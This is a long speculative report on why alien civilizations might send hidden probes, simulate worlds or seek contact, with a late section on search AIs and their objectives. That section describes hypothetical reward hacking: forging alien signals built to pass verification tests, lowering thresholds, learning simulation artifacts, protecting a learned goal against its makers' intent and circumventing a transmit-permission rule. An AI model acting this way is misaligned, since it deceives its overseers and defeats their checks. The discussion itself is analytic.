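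Lane puts these first probes at lifeless places with enough energy and raw material. From there they use telescopes to watch the planets in their spheres, and send a second kind of probe to any that deserve a closer look. Our watcher 100 light-years from a planet with life could be one of these first probes, millions of years old and very far from its makers.

A station would have to decide early whether to send a probe. At 1% of light speed, a probe takes 10,000 years to reach the edge of the station's sphere. If it left at the first visible sign of farming, the farmers' descendants could have spacecraft by the time it arrived, as we do. Lane would ideally send the second probes before any technology appears, and thinks plentiful complex life might be reason enough to investigate. That policy would send probes to many planets where nothing dangerous will ever happen.

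### What a hidden probe can do

A probe that stays hidden near an inhabited planet is sometimes called a lurker. Lane argues that lurkers have big advantages over even the most advanced telescopes.

The simplest advantage of a probe is that it can get close. Seeing detail one metre across from 100 light-years away takes a telescope wider than the Earth's orbit, but a telescope 61 centimetres wide is enough from an orbit 1,000 kilometres up. A probe as far away as the Moon would be harder to notice, but it would need a telescope 234 metres wide to see the same detail.

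A lurker can also land and take samples. It could read genomes, dig up fossils and examine the sea under an ice sheet. It can listen to radio signals too weak to cross interstellar space, and it can tap cables if it risks getting close enough. Strong encryption would still keep it from reading messages it intercepted, but it might see what people typed before they encrypted it.

A probe's findings are useful to the sender only once they arrive. By Hippke's figures, a video or a genome takes about two hours to send at a million bits per second, but 250 years at one bit per second. Data rates fall with the square of the distance, so over a distance of 100 light-years the link could limit what the sender learns more than the instruments do. Relay stations along the way would help. A probe can also analyze the data itself and send only the results, but then the sender has to rely on it to select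 what is interesting.

The greatest difference is in *P*, the power to act. A lurker has already made the journey, so it could respond to a dangerous machine within days, or rescue the inhabitants from an asteroid they hadn't noticed. But it can act in time only if its makers have let it do so without waiting 200 years for permission.

### What can go wrong

The longer a lurker stays, the more likely somebody is to find it. Lane expects some probes to be discovered or even captured eventually, but doesn't think this would matter much as long as they don't reveal where they came from. The inhabitants would probably be too far behind to understand the technology.

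A 2023 paper by the astronomer Graeme Smith, described on Centauri Dreams, gives some support for this. Smith supposes that a civilization keeps launching faster probes, so that later ones overtake earlier ones. For example, a probe sent to Earth at 1% of light speed might take 10,000 years to arrive. Another sent 500 years later at 10% of light speed would arrive only 1,500 years after the first was launched. The first probe to arrive is therefore likely to be an advanced one, and the farther it has come, the wider the gap between its technology and the inhabitants' is likely to be.

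A probe might be far beyond anything on the planet when it arrives, but a million years later the inhabitants might be better engineers than its makers were. A self-replicating probe would be especially valuable to capture, because it carries instructions for everything it can build. The makers could reduce this risk by using Lane's two kinds of probe, keeping the replicators at lifeless stations and sending only simple observers to inhabited worlds. A lurker could also send its reports to a relay, so that its beam didn't point towards home.

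Secrecy doesn't protect against a probe whose goals have changed. A copying error could change them, and so could learning. Lane would let an artificial general intelligence, or living beings made on arrival, run the probes, and a mind that has studied a planet for a hundred thousand years may come to care about it. That might be good for the planet, but it isn't what the sender built the probe to do. A probe that can't learn or revise its goals is safer in this respect, but it will cope badly with anything its makers didn't foresee.

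The senders can also change. Any order that reaches the planet is at least 100 years old, and the probe's first instructions are at least 1,000 years old by the time it starts work. If the senders told it to destroy any technology that looked dangerous and later decide they would rather talk, their message calling off the attack may arrive too late.

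## Whether simulation could replace a visit

A watcher could avoid the dangers of sending a probe by simulating other worlds at home, using a computer model that runs a world's history forward from chosen starting conditions. Nobody on the other planet can find or capture the simulation, so it brings no risk of exposure. If the watcher could also learn everything from it that a probe could reveal, *K* would be close to zero and curiosity would be no reason to travel.

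### The case for staying at home

The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes an argument of this kind in *Practical arguments*, a note to his book *A New Kind of Science*. He says that trade has been a key motive for human exploration, and that it requires each side to have something the other wants. But he argues that a civilization that knows the fundamental laws of physics can in principle compute everything that is possible in our universe, including any machine or material that others might invent, so it doesn't need to trade for them.

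Wolfram thinks the results of irreducible computations might still be worth trading. A computation is irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out every step, and a civilization could avoid that work by trading for the result. But he thinks it would do better to build computers with smaller parts. Shrinking the parts to a hundredth of their width would fit a million times as many into the same volume. A civilization would gain about as much by pooling its computers with those of a million others of the same size, but it would then have to wait 200 years for each reply.

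But parts can shrink only so far. After that, an agent that always wants more computing has to fetch more matter and energy, though not from inhabited systems in particular. Wolfram's argument therefore still works against visits to other civilizations, even if it doesn't work against travel. He also expects different extraterrestrials to do different things, with at least some sending signals or spacecraft. (He adds that people have long imagined immortal, disembodied minds when they imagined heaven, and that they talk about music and thought there but essentially never about exploration. This is charming, but it is evidence about people.)

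According to Centauri Dreams, the philosopher Clément Vidal thinks there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. The observable universe is about 27 factors of ten larger than the height of a person, while the Planck length, where known physics stops working, is about 35 factors of ten smaller. Small things are also close together, so the speed of light causes little delay. But 20 of those 35 factors lie below the width of a proton, and nobody knows whether anything can be built there.

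Fast minds would have another reason to stay at home. Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, imagines civilizations living in simulated environments that run much faster than the outside world. At a million times normal speed, exchanging messages over 100 light-years would seem to take 200 million years, and waiting for a probe's first report would seem to take 1.1 billion. Spigler suggests that such civilizations may prefer not to colonize the Galaxy on a large scale, but he doesn't think they could cut themselves off from the outside world. Mathematics and philosophy may need little contact with it, but science needs experimental data, and a simulation can't supply data that nobody has collected.

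In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2011), the futurist John Smart goes further and proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations move into "inner space", becoming smaller, denser and more efficient until they end up in something like a black hole. He borrows a distinction from biology between evolution, which is creative and hard to predict, and development, which follows a set course, as when an embryo grows into an adult. Smart thinks the universe has both. Species, technologies and knowledge would differ unpredictably from one civilization to another, but the move inward would be part of development, and a civilization that resisted it would be a rare developmental failure.

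Smart's evidence is that the most complex things in the universe have occupied smaller and smaller regions. Matter once filled space, then galaxies formed, then life appeared on planets, and then people built cities. Self-aware computers may come next and take up even less room. Smart accepts that complex systems also sometimes spread outward, but he says they always stop at some limit.

This trend doesn't show that advanced civilizations stop sending things out. People crowded into cities and launched space probes in the same century. The comparison with embryos also needs more support than Smart gives it. Embryos rarely fail late in development because natural selection has worked on their ancestors for a very long time. For civilizations to be equally reliable, universes would also have to reproduce and undergo selection. Smart considers this plausible but can't show it, and he admits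 that today's science may be unable to prove the hypothesis. Without that reliability, Hart's objection applies, because a few civilizations that resisted the trend could still fill the Galaxy.

Spigler points out that transcension and his own idea have opposite effects on time. Clocks run slow near a black hole, so a civilization there would experience a shorter wait for a probe. Transcension would therefore remove impatience as a reason for staying home.

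Smart doesn't expect civilizations to compute what their neighbours know, either. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he speculates that black-hole-like domains might connect civilizations almost instantly. They could then compare their science and experience, which he calls locally unique and incomplete. The published version of *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) gives this as a reason not to disturb anyone beforehand. Messages and probes could make the civilizations that received them more alike, so there would be less to learn when they finally met. This argument depends on their real histories having value, and it doesn't rule out a probe that nobody noticed, since that wouldn't affect those histories.

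### Simulating the rivals

A watcher may care less about any particular planet than about what is out there in general. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, suggest that any extraterrestrial intelligence would want to know why it doesn't see others. To find out, it could simulate many possible civilizations and record how often they survive and what they become. Turchin and colleagues call this a Fermi simulation.

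*Our Reality*, an essay arguing that our world is probably a simulation of this sort, gives a military reason for running one. A superintelligence that is expanding through space may eventually meet others. The range of minds that can evolve is much smaller than the enormous range of possible superintelligences, so it makes sense to simulate evolved species and see which superintelligences they build. The results would help the simulator decide how much of its resources to devote to weapons. If it could infer the values of distant superintelligences, it might avoid some wars or arrange some trades before meeting them. The strategy could be sensible even if we don't live in such a simulation.

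The computing power needed to simulate a world depends on the level of detail. By Turchin and colleagues' figures, simulating one human mind takes between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ operations per second, so simulating eight billion would take roughly 10²⁵ to 10³⁰. Simulating every atom is much harder. If a computer needed one atom of memory for each atom it simulated, simulating the Earth would require memory about as massive as the Earth itself.

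Readers of *Our Reality* suggested ways to use less computation. One pointed out that engineers don't simulate aeroplanes molecule by molecule. Another suggested concentrating on moments whose outcome is uncertain. If 900 of 1,000 simulated planets end up the same way every time, and the other 100 are evenly balanced between outcomes, rerunning the 900 would reveal almost nothing new.

The last stage of the simulation may also be dangerous, because a simulated superintelligence might find a way to affect the real world. *Our Reality* suggests stopping the simulation before a superintelligence appears and inferring what it would do, but its behaviour is what the simulator wanted to learn. Spigler adds that even a moderate speedup would make it hard to follow what was happening inside the simulation. For an agent worried about superintelligent rivals, the risks of simulation may be larger than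 the risk that somebody finds a probe.

*Our Reality* also lists reasons why the plan might be pointless. Game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another. A superintelligence might be able to estimate what the others are like without running any histories. Or intelligent life might be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that a superintelligence will probably never meet another.

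### Which history happened?

Suppose a planet's history depended on 100 independent events, each with two equally likely outcomes. There would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, so one run of a perfect simulation would have about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of matching the real one. A computer that ran a trillion histories every second would need about 40 billion years, on average, to produce a match.

Even then, the watcher wouldn't know which run matched the planet's history. All the histories follow the same laws and are equally probable, so only evidence from the planet can show which one is real. If telescopes reveal how 30 of the 100 events turned out, about 10²¹ histories still fit everything the watcher has seen.

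One might hope to do better by measuring the planet very precisely and calculating forward from there. But in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, and a forecast remains useful for about

*t* = *τ* ln(*a*/*e*)

where *e* is the error in the starting data, *a* is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and *τ* is the error-growth time, in which a small error becomes 2.718 times as large. Making the data a million times more precise adds ln(1,000,000), or about 14, error-growth times. If *τ* is three days, which is plausible for large weather systems, that is an extra 41 days. To add 1,000 years, the data would have to improve by a factor with more than 52,000 digits. Turchin and colleagues note that quantum uncertainty, along with sheer complexity, prevents even the most advanced simulation from predicting the real world.

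This also limits how much detail the simulator can leave out. If it wants averages, it can ignore small causes, because they tend to cancel out over many runs. But any of them might have changed the outcome on a single planet, so it has to include them to find out what happened there.

A simulation can show the watcher how likely different kinds of worlds are, but not the state of an actual one. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of cards can work out how often a shuffled deck deals four aces, but they have to see a player's hand to know which cards are in it.

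Take a watcher 100 light-years from Earth that sees us as we were in 1926 and has an excellent model of industrial species. It might find that nearly every run discovers nuclear fission within a few decades, since the physics is the same in all of them. It would not find out whether we had then fought a nuclear war. (A probe in orbit would know, but its report would also be a century old when it reached home. The watcher would still need a simulation to estimate what had happened since.)

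How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose simulations show that 10% of planets like this one produce a rival. At that chance, a perfect report was worth 4.5 units in the earlier example. Further runs can't replace the report, because 10% is already the right frequency. If the simulations had shown 0.1% instead, the watcher would build no defence and the report would be worth less than 0.1 units. A simulation can therefore greatly reduce the value of a visit without revealing anything about the planet itself.

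A watcher that has to make one plan for all the civilizations it might meet, however, needs only the frequencies, and a good enough simulation would provide them.

### Why real histories might be valuable

The writer Magnus Vinding bases an argument for visiting on the problem of how a watcher would know whether its simulation was any good. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens*, he argues that advanced aliens would most plausibly come to Earth for information about how life evolves here, including how it will evolve in future. He calls this the info gain hypothesis. He claims only that this motive is more likely than any other single one, not that it is more likely than all the others together.

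He argues that complex life may be very rare, so each new example could greatly change a watcher's expectations. Simulations of other civilizations would probably be much more accurate if they used data from real evolutionary histories. The results could inform decisions with enormous stakes, because expanding civilizations that each hold many galaxies may one day meet, and each would want to know beforehand what the others are like. Species and cultures that never built a powerful civilization would also be useful data, since they might have built one under slightly different conditions.

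The second step seems right, because running a simulation more times doesn't correct a mistake in it. Suppose half of all technological species become expansionist, but a faulty model puts the figure at 10%. A million runs will give an answer very close to 10%, and their close agreement may make the watcher more confident in it.

The watcher's own history is a poor check on any estimate of how often intelligence evolves, because every watcher comes from a world where it did. That would be true even if only one living world in a billion produced intelligence. The watcher therefore has no fair test until it studies a second world.

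Vinding's *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures* starts where Wolfram's argument ends, with civilizations that have solved fundamental physics. He expects their technology to become very similar as they approach the same physical limits. Each would then have less to gain from the others' inventions, but their values, institutions and ways of making decisions could still differ. He suggests that information about these differences might be what such civilizations want most, because their success could depend on how well they predict and deal with one another.

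Vinding also thinks that a civilization close to the limits of technology would be especially informative, because so much changes at that stage and because it most resembles the civilizations the watcher expects to meet. A watcher with this motive might even stop the inhabitants from destroying themselves, since it would learn more about future expanders from a civilization that survived.

All of this is speculative, as Vinding says repeatedly, and it assumes that civilizations will meet and that a young civilization resembles the older one it becomes. If superintelligences usually replace their makers and share little with them, a detailed history of the makers could be a poor guide to the superintelligences.

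### How many worlds are enough?

The watcher may need only a few real histories. Suppose it has two models and considers them equally likely. In one, 90% of technological species expand into space, and in the other only 10% do. If it studies a single real species and that species expands, the probability of the first model rises to 90%. A second such case raises it to about 99%. More similar models take more cases to tell apart. If the two figures were 55% and 45%, the watcher would typically need about 110 cases to become 90% sure. But models that close will often lead to the same plan, in which case the watcher doesn't need to know which is right.

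The value of each further world also falls quickly. When a watcher estimates an average from a random sample of *n* worlds, the variance of the estimate, a standard measure of uncertainty, is proportional to 1/*n*. The second world halves the variance. The eleventh removes less than 1% of the variance that a single world leaves, and the 1,001st removes about a millionth of it. An old civilization that has already studied a thousand living worlds would therefore have little statistical reason to visit one more.

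This is a strong reply to Vinding if inhabited worlds are common, but not if they are rare. A watcher that can reach only three civilizations will run out of them before another visit becomes superfluous. Rarity makes each visit more valuable but limits the number of visits. Either way, a watcher with this motive would probably send probes to a modest number of worlds, unless it wants unusual cases as well as averages, since one civilization that fits none of the usual patterns could matter more to its defences than a thousand ordinary ones.

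The watcher could also do much of the calibrating with telescopes. Zuckerman's guesses imply about 22 living planets near it, and these would have different ages. It could learn how oxygen builds up in a planet's air by comparing young planets with old ones instead of following one for billions of years, just as astronomers work out the life of a star by looking at many stars of different ages. If its simulations predict that half of all living planets have oxygen after three billion years, it can check this from home.

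A watcher with telescopes can't so easily check how intelligent species think and govern themselves, which Vinding expects an advanced civilization to care about most. With a large enough receiver, it could learn a good deal from a species that broadcast its news and films, but very little from a quiet one. So telescopes are likely to improve the early parts of a simulated history much more than the last part, when intelligent species are present, and a probe would be worth sending to study that part.

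### Reasons that aren't about knowledge

A watcher that wants to keep a rival from arising needs *P*, the power to act. Simulation can't provide that, because even a perfect prediction of an attack doesn't stop it. Vinding doubts that preventing a rival could be the main reason for studying us, because aliens who only wanted to remove the threat would presumably have done so long ago. In the *Essays* he describes a watcher with both motives, which learns what it can from a rising civilization and permanently halts that civilization's development just before the two become evenly matched. The watcher has to be there already to get the timing right, because a probe sent in response to a warning would arrive far too late.

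A civilization that wanted to help the inhabitants of another world would also have to reach them, since simulating a rescue would be useful only as practice. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for probes that would relieve the suffering of wild creatures on other planets. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, likes the idea but doubts that humans would do it. Life elsewhere may be mostly bacteria and plants, or intelligent like robots, without feelings that we would care about. Environmentalists would ask us to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not want to spend the energy unless they could also mine the planets. An alien civilization could have the same disagreements.

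Some agents have final goals that refer to the real world. A simulation can help them pursue these goals but can't achieve them on its own. The cataloguer of living worlds from the start of this report could simulate a billion species, but none would belong in its catalogue, because it wants to list what exists. Simulation would also be insufficient for an agent that wants the actual inhabitants of a planet to be healthy, or wants to know what really happened to them.

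Other goals don't refer to anything in the outside world. An agent that wants endless variety can produce it at home. One that wants company could create simulated companions, and Spigler sees no reason to consider them less real than anyone else. Omohundro's badly designed chess robot, which cares only about the number in its register, wouldn't need opponents. One way to tell whether an agent has goals of this kind is to ask whether it would accept a perfect copy of what it wants, knowing that it was a copy. Neither answer is irrational, so we can't assume that very intelligent beings would all retreat into simulations, or that none would.

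### Simulated suffering

If simulated minds are as real as others, they can presumably suffer, and a watcher that cares about suffering has to count this as a reason not to simulate them. Tomasik warns that a superintelligence might run vast numbers of simulations of evolution to learn what sorts of extraterrestrials exist. These could include many copies of wild animals, most of which die in pain soon after birth. Even without the animals, a million reruns of a history like ours that simulated every human mind would contain around 10¹⁷ lives, since about 100 billion people have lived on Earth so far.

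Watching a real planet doesn't add to the suffering there, while a detailed simulation might create new beings who suffer. This gives a compassionate watcher a reason to prefer telescopes or a hidden probe to such a simulation. The comparison changes if the watcher wants to experiment. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* argues that simulated tests could be more ethical than real ones, by reducing the participants' suffering or letting them consent. Simulating a plague without conscious victims is better than releasing one on an inhabited world.

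Turchin and colleagues describe a compromise in which benevolent simulators switch off a mind's experience during intense pain and leave it with false memories of the episode. A simpler way to prevent suffering would be to leave out conscious minds, but readers of *Our Reality* disagreed about whether that would work. One thought that simplified models might predict roughly what kind of AI a species would build. Another thought that decision-makers' brains would need detailed simulation, though everyone else could be simulated much more crudely. If predicting a choice requires a detailed model of the mind that makes it, a simulator can't get accurate answers without creating somebody who may suffer.

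An indifferent watcher would not face this dilemma, because it would consider only the computing power a simulation needs. The civilizations most willing to replace visits with detailed simulations may therefore be the ones that care least about the minds inside them.

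## Whether an AI built to search would want contact

A civilization might build a program to look for others, keep improving it for centuries, and end up with a general intelligence that still has its original purpose. If so, we could guess the final goal of at least one kind of alien mind without knowing anything about its makers. Suppose the watcher 100 light-years from a planet with life is a machine like this. It might not want to meet the inhabitants, even though it was built to find them, because searching and meeting are different goals and the machine may not have learned either of them.

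### Is the goal possible, and is it likely?

Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence could want contact. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. Under the weak version, nearly every pairing of an intelligence level with a goal is compatible in some environment, which is enough to allow a contact-seeking superintelligence somewhere. Under the strong version, nearly every pairing works in any environment, which implies that such a machine could keep its goal even among neighbours who attacked anyone who called out.

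Neither version of the thesis gives the probability that a machine would want contact. A superintelligence that only wants to count craters is possible in the same sense as one that wants contact. As *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) points out about artificial minds in general, we shouldn't expect people to build something just because they could. How likely a machine is to want contact depends on how machines get their goals, which the thesis doesn't cover.

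*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis assumes an absolute separation between intelligence, which finds the means, and values, which set the ends, and that this is highly unrealistic. If so, a machine that had learned enough about minds to talk with aliens would probably have acquired other values too, and searching might be only one of them. Its behavior would then be harder to predict, since its other values could include either friendliness or caution.

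A clever machine might also reconsider its goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, asks whether a superintelligence would ever revise a final goal after reflecting on it. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would normally have reason to protect the goal it has. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an exception, in which an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be readier to make deals with it. A machine that wants conversation might likewise find it useful to become harmless. But strangers 100 light-years away can't inspect its program, so the change would help only if the machine could prove it to them.

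### Four things a search might be for

The makers could give the machine at least four objectives. A capable optimizer, a system very good at finding whatever raises its score, would behave differently under each.

The AI's builders might tell it to report candidate signals. If every report earned credit, the easiest way for it to earn more would be to lower its standard for a candidate. Breakthrough Listen's search system at MeerKAT, a radio telescope in South Africa, initially records narrow-band signals at least six times as strong as the noise, to balance sensitivity against false alarms (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026, *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT*). If the noise follows a bell curve, lowering that threshold to five would let through about 290 times as many random fluctuations. An AI that lost credit for false alarms would have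 reason to build better telescopes instead.

Either way, it only has to receive signals. It could signal the planet, hoping for a reply to report, but the reply would take 200 years. At MeerKAT's present rate of about 29,000 new stars a month, it could check nearly 70 million other stars in that time.

A machine told to maximize confirmed detections would earn nothing from a false alarm, but it could try to influence whoever decides what counts as confirmed. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes an accidental false signal, BLC1, that seemed to come from Proxima Centauri and passed every check the programme had at the time. The team rejected it only after finding similar signals while the telescope was pointing elsewhere. Breakthrough Listen now has a formal procedure that includes locating the source, comparing the signal with known interference, observing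 again and testing for instrument faults. A superintelligence could learn these tests and design a signal to pass them. In 2023, as an exercise, a European spacecraft at Mars sent a simulated alien message to Earth, and several telescopes received it. A machine with its own spacecraft could secretly send a similar message.

Honest searching might bring the machine far less reward than forgery. On Zuckerman's guesses, about 22 planets within 100 light-years have life. If each had a 1% chance of detectable technology, an honest search of them all would bring 0.22 confirmed detections on average. By hiding a transmitter far outside its own planetary system, the machine could get a false detection confirmed almost every time, and could repeat the trick just as easily. It could meet its objective even if no other civilization existed. Stricter tests help only while the testers are better at spotting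 forgeries than the machine is at making them. If the makers accepted only an answer to a question as proof, the machine would have a reason to make contact or to forge the answer.

The makers might instead want it to learn as much as possible about other civilizations. If they measured knowledge crudely, by counting recorded bits, a recording of radio static would be worth as much as a recording of a conversation of the same size. With a more sensible measure, the machine would have to weigh what the inhabitants could tell it against the chance to study them undisturbed.

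Suppose a hidden probe learns one unit a year from an undisturbed civilization. Revealing itself would bring 500 units at once, because the inhabitants could answer questions. It would also cut later learning to 0.2 units a year, because the probe would then be partly studying its own influence. If nothing threatens the civilization, each year of waiting adds 0.8 units, and the 500 will still be available later. So the probe should stay hidden. If the civilization has a chance *h* of ending each year, however, a year's wait also loses 500*h* on average. The probe should then wait only if

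*h* < 0.8/500

which is 0.16% a year. With these invented numbers, it should quietly watch a stable civilization but question one that is close to destroying itself.

Only the goal of two-way exchange requires contact, since the inhabitants can't knowingly converse with a machine they haven't heard of. That goal can also give the machine a reason to visit. By radio from 100 light-years away, it could complete 50 exchanges in 10,000 years. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 1,000 years to arrive, but could then exchange messages every few seconds. If conversations with the probe count toward the goal, the machine should send one. It would have reason to keep the inhabitants alive and talking, but not necessarily to tell them the truth. It could also cheat by settling a copy of itself at another star and talking to that, unless its goal requires a partner with an independent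 origin. If one exchange is enough, it may have no reason to continue after the first reply.

An AI might even send itself as a message. It would transmit instructions for a computer and a program, and if the inhabitants built the computer and ran the program, a copy of the AI would be at the planet after about 100 years instead of 1,000. The philosopher Susan Schneider, writing in Nautilus in 2016, raised the related possibility that malicious superintelligences could infect the AI systems of other planets with viruses. Sending the message would only be contact, but the copy could gain much of the power of a visitor, so the method might suit an AI that wanted resources as well as one that wanted conversation. But it can't work unless the inhabitants have the technology to follow the instructions, and careful inhabitants could store and study the message without running anything in it.

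The makers may never have said clearly which objective they meant. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that even a civilization with a convincing reason for its values might treat them as uncertain and hedge. A machine that was similarly unsure could keep listening and put off contact, because it can always make contact later but can't undo it. This reasoning applies only if the machine also has the goal of doing what its makers meant, which somebody would have had to give it.

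### What search programs optimize now

Breakthrough Listen's latest large result covers 18 galaxy clusters containing nearly two trillion stars. The MeerKAT telescope observed them between July and December 2023 while doing other astronomy. Último Segundo's *Cientistas procuram alienígenas em quase 2 trilhões de estrelas* (2026) reports that the system recorded more than 6.3 million radio signals, none of them a credible sign of alien technology.

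According to AiF's *Результата ноль. Астрономы исследовали 2 трлн звёзд в поисках разума*, fewer than two stars per trillion in the sample can have a continuous transmitter that the search would have detected. The search found nothing among two trillion stars, which implies a limit of about this size. If the true figure were 1.5 per trillion, the search would have found three on average, with only about a 5% chance of finding none. But at such distances, MeerKAT could detect only exceptionally powerful, steady transmitters aimed at Earth.

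A search of a single planetary system can detect much weaker transmitters. *A Narrowband Technosignature Search Toward the Hycean Candidate K2-18b* (2026) found no artificial signal from a planet that may have a global ocean. The search could have detected a steady transmitter broadcasting 10¹² to 10¹³ watts in all directions, or a twentieth to half of the power humanity uses.

A transmitter on a turning planet changes speed relative to us, so its frequency drifts. The main search at MeerKAT adds up the received power along many possible drifts and records any signal that stands out, without using machine learning. Elsewhere in Breakthrough Listen, AI does much of the sorting, as *The Robots are Coming* (Croft, 2026) describes.

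Some of these programs are classifiers, which learn to label signals from examples. Peter Ma and colleagues trained one on real recordings to which they had added simulated signals. It learned to recognize signals that appear only when the telescope points at the target star, which makes local interference less likely. They ran it on observations of 820 nearby stars. They found new candidates, including eight in recordings that astronomers had already searched with older methods, but none reappeared when they looked again.

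Other programs look for anything unusual, without being given a description of an alien signal. One method trains a network to reproduce ordinary data, then flags whatever the network reproduces badly. But what counts as unusual depends on the data the network is given. In a system for finding odd supernovae, one network examined each object's images, another its changes in brightness, and a third a table of its properties, and they often disagreed about which objects were strange.

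None of these programs has a goal about aliens the way a planning agent would. A classifier is trained to label signals correctly. Researchers then judge it by its precision, the share of flagged signals that are genuine, and its recall, the share of genuine signals that it flags. In practice, the "genuine" signals are nearly always simulated. This is closest to the objective of reporting candidates. In Keith Cooper's article *In the search for alien life*, Croft says that with a good enough anomaly detector, the nature of superintelligences almost doesn't matter for the search, because astronomers can work out afterwards what they are doing. If a mind grew out of such a detector and kept its purpose, it might want strange data more than contact, and once it had found a few civilizations, the next would no longer seem strange.

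Many telescopes also produce too much data to keep, so a program has to choose almost immediately what to save. If the program is scored only on what it saves, deleting a real signal doesn't lower its score. Croft recommends keeping a small sample of the rejected data so that researchers can look for mistakes.

### Why the learned goal may differ

A trained system doesn't automatically pursue the objective its makers wrote down. Training makes behaviour that scored well more likely, and it can't distinguish between two aims that lead to the same behaviour in every training example. Nobody has a confirmed alien signal to train on, so a search system trained on simulated signals could learn to look for either alien transmitters or whatever traces the simulation software leaves in the data. It would score the same either way until a real signal arrived.

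Current AI systems sometimes optimize for the score instead of the task. In 2021, the SETI project Breakthrough Listen held a public contest to find simulated signals hidden in real telescope data, and more than 750 teams entered. The organizers had to restart the contest partway through because of a leak in the test data, and the winning entry then exploited subtleties in how they had added the signals. Because people designed the entries, this isn't clear evidence of what a network would do when left to itself, but it does show that a system can score well on simulated signals by learning features of the simulation.

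An experiment from 2025 shows how much a search can depend on its simulated examples. Pardo and colleagues divided observations of about 800 stars with each of three receivers into roughly 100 billion small pieces. A program described each piece by 15 statistics and placed it on a two-dimensional map. Comparing the pieces with the region where simulated signals landed reduced their number by a factor of 100,000. After further ranking, people inspected about 20,000 pieces by eye and rejected all the candidates. A real signal that landed far from the simulated ones might never have reached a person. Croft considers the search thorough because it assumed little about a signal's shape, but he warns that recovering simulated signals doesn't prove a search is sensitive to every possible kind of signal.

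Interference can also resemble the training examples. The Brighter Side of News' *Comprehensive planetary search detected an unexplained radio signal from K2-155* describes a network trained partly on synthetic signals and applied to 33 planetary systems. The network helped pick out a signal from the direction of a star 238 light-years away. But the signal was strong in only one polarization, and similar ones appeared in observations of three other stars, so the researchers think interference is the more plausible explanation.

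These problems would be worse for a machine meant to converse with aliens, because its trainers would have no real conversations to train it on and would have to use simulated partners. The machine might learn to seek contact with other civilizations, to keep any partner talking, or to please whoever judged the conversations. If it learned to keep any partner talking, it could talk to simulated partners at home and never contact another civilization. Once it was capable enough to protect its goals, it would protect the one it had learned, even if it understood that its makers had intended a different one.

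Schneider gives another reason not to infer a machine's goals from the task it was built for. Even if the first superintelligent AIs inherit their makers' goals, as Miletić expects, she thinks they could change beyond recognition as they improve themselves.

### Search tools or general-purpose systems?

The conjecture assumes that the search program itself becomes the superintelligence. Human search programs don't seem to be heading that way. Croft describes a system in which fast models that need little computing power examine all the data, and more demanding models look only at what the fast ones select. A model that spent several seconds on each image couldn't keep up with a telescope. One detector at the Allen Telescope Array in California, built to find natural radio bursts, runs 150 times faster than it has to, according to MacMahon and Czech. Engineers have reason to make such a detector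 faster and more accurate, but not to give it preferences about what to do next.

The broader abilities are coming from more general AI systems. Breakthrough Listen is testing whether general models that handle both text and images can judge candidate signals and explain their decisions. Rojas (2026), in *AI agents now steer SETI's telescope hunt for alien signals*, reports that agents at the Allen Telescope Array can now point the instrument, correct the data and analyse them after a single request in plain language. *MAASAI* (2026) lists other astronomy agents that plan observations, assess proposals for telescope time and write analysis code. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) describes giving a search of simulated data to commercial coding agents that weren't built for astronomy. Croft used two chatbots to help brainstorm and outline his review.

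If other civilizations develop AI the way we do, a superintelligence that searches for aliens will more likely be a general-purpose system assigned to the job than one built for it. Most of its goals would then come from its earlier training, and it might stop searching when the assignment ended. Whether it made contact would depend on what its makers asked for and allowed. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes AI agents that run a solar telescope, with six layers of protection meant to keep the telescope safe even when the AI is wrong. A civilization could likewise let its AI listen freely but require it to get permission before transmitting. That rule might not stop a superintelligence that badly wanted contact, but a system that had only been asked to search would have little reason to get around it.

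This is the experience of one species over a few years, so the conjecture could still be true elsewhere. A civilization might care more about the search than about any other use of AI, and assign its best systems to it from the start. A general-purpose system could also outlive its makers with the search as its last instruction. It would then behave much like a machine that had grown out of a search program.

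The conjectured route leads to a superintelligence that wants contact only if the search program itself becomes superintelligent, the program is meant to seek two-way exchange, and training gives it that objective. If each condition had an independent one-in-three chance of being met, all three would hold about 4% of the time. The chance that some superintelligence wants contact could be much higher, because a general-purpose system might want to talk for reasons unrelated to a search, such as trade or an alliance.

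## Whether to make contact or stay hidden

An intelligence could study an inhabited planet for a million years without the inhabitants learning that it exists. It would have reason to reveal itself only if it wanted something it couldn't get by watching.

### What contact could gain

A hidden probe could copy every book on the planet, but it couldn't ask the inhabitants what they meant or get them to try an experiment. Their answers might not be very useful to an old civilization, though. In a reply to *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, an essay by the science-fiction writer David Brin, the economist Robin Hanson argues that anyone who hears us is probably thousands or millions of years ahead, so they might learn little from us even if we learned a lot from them. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, doesn't expect trade in goods either, because an advanced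 civilization could make any physical object at home once it knew how, and it could collect that knowledge in secret.

Two civilizations might also cooperate against a common danger, such as an expanding neighbour. But a relayed warning can't arrive sooner than the light from the danger, so an ally helps only by noticing something the watcher missed.

A watcher that cares about the inhabitants could warn or help them, perhaps by explaining in its first message how to avoid a technological catastrophe. But distance delays messages, so a watcher that wants to help in time needs a probe nearby. Light from the first nuclear explosions, in 1945, won't reach a watcher 100 light-years away until 2045, and its advice on surviving nuclear weapons wouldn't reach Earth until 2145.

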